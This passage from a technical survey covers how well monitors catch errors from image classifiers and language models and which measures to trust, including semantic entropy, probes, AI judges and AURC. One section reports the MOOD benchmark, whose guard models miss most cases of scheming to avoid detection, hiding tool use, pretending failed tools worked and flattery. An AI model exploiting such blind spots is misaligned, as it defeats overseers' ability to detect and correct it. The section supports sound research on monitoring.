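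### Do unusual inputs reveal errors?

Distance and box monitors rest on the idea that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Guérin and colleagues tested this idea on three image collections, building nine shifted datasets for each. Of each nine, three had new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had images altered to fool the network. With two network designs, the 27 datasets made 54 tests. The researchers knew which images were shifted, so they could simulate a perfect monitor, which rejected every shifted image and accepted every ordinary one.

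Even this detector missed errors, because networks also fail on ordinary images. In most tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. With the other kinds of shift, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The share of errors that a detector of unusual images misses depends on how many unusual images the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 8% of familiar images and every image from a new class. On a test with 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 800 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on new ones. A detector that flags every new-class image and no familiar ones misses 800 of the 10,800 errors, or 7%. If only 100 of the images come from new classes, it misses 800 of 900, or 89%. A system that rarely receives images from new classes would be closer to the second case, so the 7% figure may make the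 detector look better than it would be in use.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: boxes, Mahalanobis distance, highest class probability, energy, and versions of the last two that cap extreme values inside the network. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at detecting shifted images. Someone who chose a monitor by its published results on unusual inputs could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

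How many errors an input monitor catches also depends on which model it protects. In one test by Khokhar and colleagues, a second classifier screened the network traffic and rejected the same 22% of inputs whichever model it protected. This caught 79% of a random forest's errors but only 6% of those of a naive Bayes classifier, which failed on different inputs. On the leak data, the same kind of check caught over 99% of the random forest's errors with almost no false alarms. About 12% of the test data there was of a kind absent from training, and the forest was wrong on 12.6% of cases. Almost all its errors were therefore probably on unfamiliar data, which would explain why looking for unusual inputs worked so well.

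Another objection, from Li and colleagues, is that confidence scores are poor detectors of unusual inputs. A muddy sign that could read 30 or 50 gets low confidence although the network has seen many like it. That alarm is a mistake if the goal is to detect unusual inputs, but it is useful in an output monitor because the model may well be wrong. The objection matters more when an image belongs to no known class but gets a confident answer. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles, larger models and combinations of several scores do not fix this, because the underlying network has still learned only to tell its known classes apart.

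Defenders of these monitors reply that unusual inputs are worth refusing even if the model might be right. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that this appeals to safety engineers because developers must argue before deployment that a system is safe enough under stated conditions, using evidence from tests under those conditions. Outside those conditions, the guarantees no longer hold, and no one can show that a correct output is more than luck. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, agree that with unknown data it is sometimes "better to be safe than sorry".

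This is a good reason to install such a monitor, but not to rely on it to catch errors in familiar conditions. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge those errors, giving the example of a traffic sign that the network failed to learn because engineers had tuned its training for the best overall score. Refusing inputs also has drawbacks, particularly in an aircraft, which cannot simply stop. Guérin has since proposed a compromise with Dario and colleagues. They call detecting unusual inputs at best a rough proxy for detecting errors, but keep it as one of three complementary kinds of monitoring and note that aviation regulators want it.

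### From chance to SPROUT

Early evidence on statistical monitors was discouraging. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three of them on 79 datasets and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random monitor. One reconstructed each image and raised an alarm if the result was poor, one used boxes, and one used an adjusted confidence score. In one test, the researchers gave Belgian road signs to a network trained on German ones. The reconstruction monitor missed 49% of the Belgian signs and flagged 50% of the German ones, about the same as flagging signs at random. The confidence monitor missed none of the Belgian signs but flagged 99% of the German ones.

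Performance also varied with the weather. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 for road signs in heavy snow and −0.28 for the same signs in heavy fog.

The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. Its network had about 100,000 parameters, which was small even then. The main comparison tested whether the monitors recognised unusual inputs, not whether they caught errors. The researchers also had to choose some thresholds themselves, and a badly placed threshold can make a useful score look worthless.

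More recent monitors combine several signals. Khokhar and colleagues built SPROUT, which calculates uncertainty measures for each output and passes them to a second model that accepts or rejects the output. The nine kinds of measure include the highest class probability, agreement with other classifiers, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the input. Another finds the most similar training examples and checks whether the monitored model gives them the same class as the new input.

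The second model takes only these measures as input, not the original data, so it can learn from errors on one task and be used to assess outputs on another. This eases the shortage of example errors that limits other failure predictors. For tabular data, the researchers trained it on more than 13 million outputs from nine classifiers on 26 datasets, then tested it on five other datasets.

In the best case, SPROUT caught every error and raised almost no false alarms. Logistic regression was wrong on 22.63% of cases in a dataset of network attacks, and SPROUT rejected 22.64% of its outputs. But some of the classifiers that SPROUT used, such as XGBoost, are usually much stronger than logistic regression on this kind of data. A monitor that uses a stronger model can easily catch a weak model's mistakes, and an engineer who has the stronger model might do better to use it directly.

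Other results were more mixed. For one older network classifying photographs of food, SPROUT reduced the wrong outputs that got through from 16.7% to 3.3% of all outputs, so it missed 20% of the errors. It caught nearly all errors on CIFAR-10 but only a small share on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. Expressions can be ambiguous even to people, so several networks may well misread the same face in the same way. With classifiers trained without labels, SPROUT missed fewer than half of the errors, though many still got through on one of the two datasets.

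SPROUT uses different evidence from the monitors of 2021 and has a different task, so these results do not show that those monitors have become reliable. Khokhar and colleagues calculated how much each measure contributed to the second model's decisions. For data in tables, comparisons with other classifiers, including retrained copies, contributed about 87% of the total, the monitored model's own probabilities 6%, and measures of how unusual an input was about 5%. For images, comparisons contributed 59%, probabilities 33% and reconstruction error 9%. Measures of unusualness might have contributed more if the tests had included more unusual inputs.

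SPROUT makes classification four to five times slower. Engineers can save time by leaving out the slowest measures, but for images these include the comparison with several other networks, which contributed more than any other measure.

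## How many wrong answers from language models do monitors miss?

The monitors described so far mostly check a single label or number, such as a speed limit. A language model writes free text, which is harder to check because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A monitor that compares answers word for word would wrongly report that "Paris" and "It's Paris" disagree. An answer can also be partly wrong, such as a biography that gives the right birthplace but the wrong birth year.

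Because an answer can be partly wrong, a monitor's miss rate depends on what researchers count. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, two of them wrong, and the monitor flags one of the two. It missed half of the wrong claims but no wrong answers, because one flagged claim is enough to flag the whole answer. Some studies count names and dates, some count the steps of a proof, and others count whole answers, so their miss rates are not directly comparable.

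Besides unit tests, citation checks and logic-based checks, engineers check free text in four main ways. They sample several answers and measure disagreement, look for signs of error in the model's internal activations, compare the answer with supplied documents, or ask another model to judge it. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, one of the better monitors missed 5% of wrong answers to trivia questions but 28% of made-up details in long answers.

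### Sampling several answers

The best-known sampling method measures semantic entropy, which is the spread of a model's answers over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set it out as a way to detect wrong answers:

1. The monitor puts the same question to the model several times (ten in their main tests). Language models choose words partly at random, so the answers can differ.
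2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. The monitor calculates the entropy of the groups and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

The simplest formula, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, needs only the share *p*ₖ of the answers that fall into each group *k*:

semantic entropy = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Suppose somebody asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the monitor samples five answers. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

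| Five sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Five different cities | 1.61 |
| Canberra three times, Sydney twice | 0.67 |
| Canberra five times | 0 |
| Sydney five times | 0 |

In the last row, all five answers form one group, so *p* = 1 and the entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. Five correct answers would also score 0. Since 0 is the lowest possible score, any threshold that flags the repeated "Sydney" also flags every other answer the model gives.

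Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy targets only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a different one. Averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and early models, such as LLaMA 2, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers of any kind, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.79 would miss about 56% of wrong answers at a 10% false-alarm rate.

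The grouping step can also cause false alarms. In one case, the model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The monitor treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Long answers need more steps, because two biographies of the same person can cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the entropy across each claim's questions.

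### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call mistakes like the repeated "Sydney" self-consistent errors. They took each model's most likely answer to trivia and science questions and drew 15 more at random. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, the error counted as self-consistent. They then tested several detectors twice, once on self-consistent errors and once on other errors, each time mixed with correct answers. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC ranged as follows:

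| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier that uses the model's activations, tested on new questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

The first row's result follows largely from the definition, since self-consistent errors are those on which the samples agree. Samples don't always agree on correct answers, so some correct answers score higher than the errors, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because those detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, even though the definition doesn't guarantee that they would.

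An AUROC doesn't give a miss rate, but the definition of a self-consistent error implies that a monitor that samples answers in the same way will miss practically all such errors. If they make up 30% of a model's mistakes, the monitor's miss rate cannot fall much below 30%. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer of the other errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so this minimum would be higher for them.

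A model can also be confidently wrong on a question that it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then added different text before them. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. Another described two students taking a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers then measured the model's certainty on the questions it now got wrong, using three measures, including semantic entropy.

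Simhi and colleagues set the threshold where it best separated wrong answers from right ones. Even so, 10–40% of the wrong answers counted as certain, and a monitor with that threshold would miss them. They plot the false alarms as curves, so they give no exact false-alarm rate to go with these miss rates. The same certain errors appeared under both versions more often than chance would predict. For a Llama model on trivia questions, the two sets of certain errors overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen errors.

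More samples do not solve this problem. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) calls the signal "intrinsically limited for systematic errors". Adding other signals may help. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a monitor that combines 36 signals, including answer consistency. It was tested on LLaDA, a model that fills in its answer gradually instead of writing from left to right. With false alarms on up to 30% of correct answers, the monitor missed 34%, 31% and 12% of the errors on three sets of questions.

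In long answers, one invention can make the next harder to detect. Suppose a model wrongly writes that a chemist studied in Vienna. Anything it then writes about her teachers there builds on that error, so new samples are more likely to agree. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy in four small Qwen3 models was 28–34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. Chakrabarti did not set a threshold, so the drop cannot be converted into a miss rate, but a threshold that just catches the first invention would miss many of the later ones.

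### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small failure predictor that takes a language model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally) as input. Unlike semantic entropy, it needs no extra samples, so it can flag a likely error while the model is still writing.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes for made-up names, dates and citations:

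1. Several language models wrote thousands of long answers full of specific details.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, searched the web and labelled each detail as supported or not.
3. The researchers trained a probe to predict these labels from the activations in a late layer. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe calculates a probability σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
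4. The score of a name or date is the highest probability among its tokens. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

This is the linear probe. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains a small set of extra weights inside the language model, which can slightly change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues report detection rates at a 10% false-alarm rate, which convert directly into miss rates. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, they are:

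| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details in long factual answers | 61% | 35% | 28% |
| Details in long medical answers | 74% | 35% | 29% |
| Short answers to trivia questions | 45% | 14% | 5% |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 60% | 31% | 35% |

The probes clearly beat semantic entropy, but at a 10% false-alarm rate, a long answer with 40 correct names and dates would still set off four false alarms on average. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. They also built a system that stopped and declined to answer whenever the probe raised an alarm. It reduced errors meaningfully only when it also withheld about half of its correct answers.

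The miss rates depend on how accurate the labels are. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some apparent misses may therefore be correct details that were mislabelled, and some real misses are not counted. The probes are also designed to detect false details, not false connections between real things, such as crediting a real discovery to a real scientist who didn't make it.

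Researchers disagree about how well probes work on new material. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00, but trained and tested each probe on separate parts of the same dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that probes did little better than chance outside their training data, and suggests that they pick up cues peculiar to one dataset or task. Obeso and colleagues' probes did better. Trained only on factual answers, they missed about a third of the wrong mathematics solutions, roughly half as many as semantic entropy missed. They may have worked better on new material because their training set contained about 25,000 answers on many subjects.

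### Checking the answer against documents

Many systems give the language model documents to answer from, as DoorDash does with its help articles. A monitor can split the answer into claims and check whether the documents support each one. This check doesn't require a known correct answer, but the monitor will miss an error repeated from an outdated article and flag a true statement that isn't in the documents.

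How many errors a monitor misses depends heavily on how openly the answer departs from its source. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector of numerical errors in financial text with human labels on a 50-sample subset. The detector missed 1% of overt errors but 47% of errors in the size of a figure. It also missed 46% of false claims that the text only implied, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. The human labellers agreed only moderately about implied claims, so the true miss rate for those claims is uncertain.

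Probes can do this job too. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a second model processes the text and the probe uses that model's activations, so the monitor needs no access to the model that wrote the answer. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers with labels for statements that their source documents don't support, the probe's AUROC was 0.89 for all tasks combined and 0.86 when calculated for each type of task and then averaged. Neither figure gives a miss rate, and a probe gains points in the combined one just by recognising the task, because unsupported statements are more common in some tasks than in others.

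A capable language model can also look for false statements directly. *HalluPeer* (2026) tests this on peer reviews of scientific papers, in which human annotators had found 20 such statements:

| Detector | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with extra training for this task | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B, without extra training | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with extra training | 20% | 23% |
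| Qwen2.5-7B, without extra training | 30% | 34% |

With only 20 errors, each miss changes the rate by five percentage points, so the top two rows differ by three statements. The difference in false alarms is much larger. *HalluPeer* suggests using the smaller trained model to screen reviews and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model.

### Asking another model to judge

A judge is a language model that reads a question and an answer and gives a verdict with reasons. Hard mathematics is a demanding test for judges because a solution can reach the right result through a faulty proof.

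Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. The researchers then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. A solution counts as wrong if any step is wrong, and a judge rejects it if it flags any step. Some of the results, converted to the rates used here, are:

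| Judge | Miss rate, steps | False-alarm rate, steps | Miss rate, solutions | False-alarm rate, solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 9% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% | 20% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 2.5% | 41% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 80% | 2% |

The weaker judges missed errors because they accepted nearly everything. One of them approved a proof by cases that left out a case and a proof that established a general claim for only one value.

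Miss rates are lower for whole solutions because a judge has to flag only one step to reject a faulty proof, but false alarms are usually more common for the same reason. GPT-5 accepted only 6% of the wrong solutions, but 158 of the 200 solutions were wrong. It accepted ten of those and 36 of the 42 correct ones, so 22% of the solutions it accepted were wrong. It may also have rejected some solutions for the wrong reason, since it found the first wrong step in only 63% of the faulty solutions when Pandit and colleagues asked for it.

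*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines how judges come to accept faulty proofs. Sometimes a judge repeats the faulty reasoning and declares it valid. In other cases it supplies a missing argument and accepts the proof as if the argument had been there. The most accurate judge tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate averaged 12.3%. The paper shows the two rates separately only in a graph.

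The miss rate depends heavily on the judge's instructions. With a strict step-by-step prompt, most models missed almost no errors, but the models also rejected many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by about 27 points. Naik and colleagues also had an AI agent develop 12 prompts for gpt-oss-120B, each for finding errors in a different way. With one of them, the judge had to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs. With all 12 prompts, the judge found all but 3 of 140 errors, but only 108 with the strictest prompt alone. However, the agent had refined the prompts on those same 140 proofs, and with individual prompts the judge rejected up to 37% of correct proofs.

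Newer judges still fall short of human experts. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test in which models marked 48 solutions to competition problems from 0 to 7. Mathematicians had planted errors in the solutions. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, two human experts reached 0.76, while every model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53. In a closer comparison of four models, three were too generous, including Gemini 3 Pro, which gave about 1.4 marks too many on average. Agreement scores can't be converted into a miss rate, which is how often a judge would pass a faulty proof.

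Judges grade much better when they have a correct solution to compare with. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap models with such a solution were about as good at pass-or-fail grading as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A monitor in ordinary use seldom has one, because a system that had the correct answer would hardly need the model. Tests that supply a correct solution therefore probably overstate how well judges would perform as monitors.

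### Failures that were not in the training data

An off-the-shelf monitor's training data may already cover most known kinds of failure, so it is difficult to measure how often the monitor misses kinds that were not in its training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors and withholding some kinds of failure from the training data.

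Their benchmark, MOOD, concerns unsafe answers, not mistaken ones. The researchers trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 conversations. They kept seven kinds of unsafe behaviour out of this data and used another model to check that none had slipped in. Then they set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of safe conversations of the familiar sort. They also tried adding two detectors of unusual conversations. One was the Mahalanobis distance, and the other measured how improbable the text was to a language model trained on safe conversations. With a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, the miss rates were:

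| Unsafe behaviour | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 9% | 9% |
| Trying to control the user | 17% | 10% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 50% | 40% |
| Harmful answers to prompts designed to get round safety training | 54% | 30% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 63% | 49% |
| Hiding the use of a software tool | 97% | 98% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 99% | 99% |
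| Writing insecure code | 100% | 99% |

Feng and colleagues report an average detection rate of 38.8% for the guard model, but that average includes the familiar kinds. For the seven withheld kinds alone, the average is 31%, so the guard model misses 69%. With both detectors, the miss rate on the withheld kinds falls to 61%.

The detectors also flagged harmless conversations that looked unfamiliar. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model with both detectors flagged 98% of them. The Mahalanobis distance detector caused most of these false alarms. The guard model with that detector flagged fewer than 8% after the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to its training data.

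These rates don't apply to mistaken answers, since the guard model was trained to recognise harmful behaviour, not falsehood, but the same design could test monitors for wrong answers. An engineer could sort a model's known errors into kinds, such as wrong dates, arithmetic slips and misread documents, and train a monitor on all but one kind. The miss rate on the remaining kind, at a threshold set on correct answers, would show how well the monitor detects a kind of error it wasn't trained on. Repeating this for each kind would give a range of miss rates.

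This is more informative than training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another, because two datasets can differ in topic, length and wording as well as in their errors. It would also show whether more varied training data helps. When Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the withheld kinds and tested them on the seventh, the extra variety clearly helped with some kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference for most.

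The range would still depend on which kinds of error the engineer chose to withhold. In MOOD, the miss rate runs from 17% to 100% across kinds, so leaving out one kind can shift the average by several points. The engineer can withhold only errors that somebody has already noticed, and a new kind may be easier or harder to catch than any of them.

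## Which measures show what a monitor leaves undetected?

The miss rate is the share of a model's errors that the monitor fails to flag, but it describes only one threshold. It also ignores false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every output would have a miss rate of zero. Readers need a second figure, such as the false-alarm rate or the share of all outputs that the monitor rejects.

The miss rate can improve because the model got worse. The monitor in the constructed example missed 200 of 500 errors, or 40%. Suppose engineers retrain the model and it makes 500 more errors, all obvious enough for the monitor to catch. The miss rate falls to 20% (200 of 1,000), but 200 errors still reach the user and the fallback is used more often.

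### Comparison with random rejection

A monitor that rejected 20% of outputs at random would catch about 20% of the errors. A monitor is only worth installing if it catches a clearly larger share of the errors than the share of outputs it rejects. For some of the monitors described earlier, the two shares are:

| Monitor | Outputs rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | 12.5% | 60% |
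| Brain-bleed product, five models | 45% | 77% |
| Runway model, operating conditions | 20% | 23% |
| Runway model, inputs | 19% | 20% |
| Runway model, internal values | 11% | 20% |
| Runway model, all three | 41% | 48% |

On the runway images, the conditions monitor and the input monitor hardly beat chance. The monitor of internal values caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have, but it missed 80% of all errors.

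Dario and colleagues also tested the input and internal-values monitors on artificially degraded images. With light noise, the input monitor caught every error, but it also rejected 99.8% of the images. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it rejected 19% of the images and caught 16% of the errors, slightly worse than rejecting images at random. The internal-values monitor did worse than chance under heavy noise, rejecting 13% of the images and catching 6% of the errors.

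### AUROC and FPR95

Miss rates measured at different thresholds are hard to compare, so researchers often use a measure that covers every threshold, such as the AUROC. This is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a random wrong output as more suspicious than a random correct one.

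Suppose a model reads five road signs and a monitor ranks the readings from least to most suspicious. In that order, the readings are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Pairing each wrong reading with each right one gives six pairs. The monitor ranks the wrong reading as more suspicious in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

An AUROC doesn't show how the monitor performs at the threshold engineers will use, or how often the model errs. Suppose a model makes 500 errors and its monitor has an AUROC of 0.80. If retraining adds 500 errors that are easy to detect, the AUROC rises to about 0.90. Jaeger and colleagues point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that this distorts comparisons between monitoring methods that change how the model is trained. Each method produces its own set of errors, and a method that causes easy ones gets a better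 score.

A third common measure is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95. Work on detecting errors usually treats correct outputs as the "positives", so FPR95 is the share of errors the monitor misses when it wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs.

If correct outputs are the positives, FPR95 is the share of errors the monitor misses at a 5% false-alarm rate. If errors are the positives, it is the false-alarm rate when the monitor catches 95% of errors. The difference can be large. Suppose 80% of a model's errors are obvious and the other 20% look exactly like correct outputs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor catches all the obvious errors and 5% of the others, so it misses 19% of errors, and FPR95 is 19% under the first definition. To catch 95% of all errors, it would have to flag three quarters of the errors that look correct, and therefore three quarters of the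 correct outputs too, so FPR95 is 75% under the second.

In work on out-of-distribution inputs, FPR95 measures how often unfamiliar inputs pass the monitor, whether or not the model handles them correctly, so it isn't a miss rate for errors. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), for example, treats familiar inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when 95% of familiar ones do. Methods that improve this figure may even make error detection worse. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs often made it harder to tell right from wrong outputs, because they lowered the model's confidence in correct answers on familiar inputs.

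### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a single score that reflects both how often the model errs and how well the monitor ranks its outputs. They recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. "Coverage" here means the acceptance rate, and "risk" the false omission rate. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives a simple formula for *N* outputs in order from least to most suspicious:

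AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

Here *R*ₖ is the share of wrong outputs among the first *k*. For the five road signs, the calculation is:

| Readings accepted | Latest reading | Wrong so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | wrong | 2 | 0.400 |

The average of the last column, the AURC, is 0.197. A perfect monitor would rank both wrong readings last and get an AURC of 0.13. Random ranking would average 0.40, which is the model's error rate.

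One of Jaeger and colleagues' examples shows why they preferred AURC to AUROC. They compared ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate whether a classifier is right, with a method that averages several dropout passes and uses the highest class probability as its confidence score. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on the CIFAR photographs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 the dropout method had the lower AURC (0.067 against 0.073), so it left fewer errors among the accepted outputs on average.

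Across a wide range of tests, none of the more elaborate methods consistently beat the highest class probability. The Mahalanobis distance had a slightly better AURC than the highest class probability when a network trained on house numbers was given photographs of everyday objects (0.049 against 0.053). On ordinary test images from wildlife cameras, its AURC was far worse (0.188 against 0.086).

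Jaeger and colleagues describe AURC as a direct measure of silent failures. That holds for the system as a whole, but AURC can be a poor measure of the monitor because it also depends on how often the model errs. Lower scores are better, yet a monitor that ranks outputs at random has an AURC of 0.01 if the model errs 1% of the time, while a perfect monitor has an AURC of 0.021 if the model errs 20% of the time.

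*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) therefore uses a relative AURC, on which a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1:

relative AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) / (random AURC − perfect AURC)

For the road signs, this is (0.197 − 0.13) / (0.40 − 0.13), or 0.25.

AURC also averages over acceptance rates that may not be useful in practice. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that AURC estimates the expected risk when someone picks the acceptance rate uniformly at random. A hospital that can send at most a fifth of its scans to a specialist needs an acceptance rate of at least 80%, but AURC gives results at 10% as much weight as results at 90%. *ShiftGuard* also reports the risk at acceptance rates of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, so readers can look up the rate closest to their own.

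Papers differ in what they count as a failure and how they calculate the area. When Jaeger and colleagues test a monitor on new classes, they leave out the model's errors on familiar classes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) counts those errors and every accepted out-of-distribution input as failures. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points on the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the curve's width. For the five signs, this gives 0.196, or 0.157 without the division. The difference shrinks as the test set grows.

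Even rounding can change these measures. Jaeger and colleagues found that one accurate network's probabilities were so close to 1 that 32-bit numbers rounded 82% of its top probabilities to exactly 1, so the monitor could not rank those predictions against each other. Switching to 64-bit numbers, with the same network and images, raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 and cut the AURC by almost three quarters.

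### The weight of confident errors

Three of the four researchers who recommended AURC have since argued against it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. If the first accepted output is wrong, the risk starts at 100% and falls only slowly as more correct outputs are accepted.

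They propose the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. At each acceptance rate, it divides the number of accepted errors by all outputs instead of by the accepted ones. For the original road signs, the number of accepted errors goes 0, 0, 1, 1, 2. Dividing each by 5 and averaging gives 0.16. Two other orders show how the measures differ:

| Readings, least suspicious first | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
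|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.83 | 0.197 | 0.16 |
| right, wrong, right, wrong, right | 0.50 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.497 | 0.24 |

The last two rows have the same number of errors and the same AUROC, but moving one error to the front raises the AURC by 0.15. Relative AURC has the same problem. It is 1.36 for the last order, which is worse than random, although the AUROC is exactly at chance. In a set of 10,000 outputs, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to the AUGRC.

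For a large test set and a model with error rate *e*, Traub and colleagues show that

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *e*(1 − *e*) + ½*e*²

The area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC) is the share of all outputs that are missed errors, averaged over all acceptance rates. It equals half the chance that, of two outputs drawn at random, either both are wrong, or one is wrong and the monitor scores it as less suspicious than the correct one. If a model errs 5% of the time and the monitor's AUROC is 0.86, the AUGRC is 0.0079, or 0.79% of all outputs. Random ranking would give 2.5%, and perfect ranking about 0.1%.

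AURC can even give a better score to a system that is less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a dropout method scored better than a network trained to indicate uncertainty about its answers, although the network was more accurate and ranked its errors better. A few of the network's 446 errors, those with the highest confidence, accounted for much of its worse score. These images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the network was partly penalised for mistakes in the test data.

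The choice of measure affects published rankings. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. With either measure, no method consistently beat the highest class probability.

Confident errors pass the monitor at almost every threshold, which could justify the extra weight AURC gives them. AUGRC also gives them more weight for this reason, though less steeply. Traub and colleagues accept that the false omission rate is the right figure for a patient whose result has passed the monitor, but they object to averaging it over all thresholds when comparing methods. AUGRC still averages over acceptance rates that engineers may never use, and Traub and colleagues suggest limiting the average to a relevant range.

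### When errors differ in harm

All the measures so far weight every wrong output equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every acceptance rate, and therefore the same AURC, even though their errors differ in seriousness. For example, misreading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is usually less serious than misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30.

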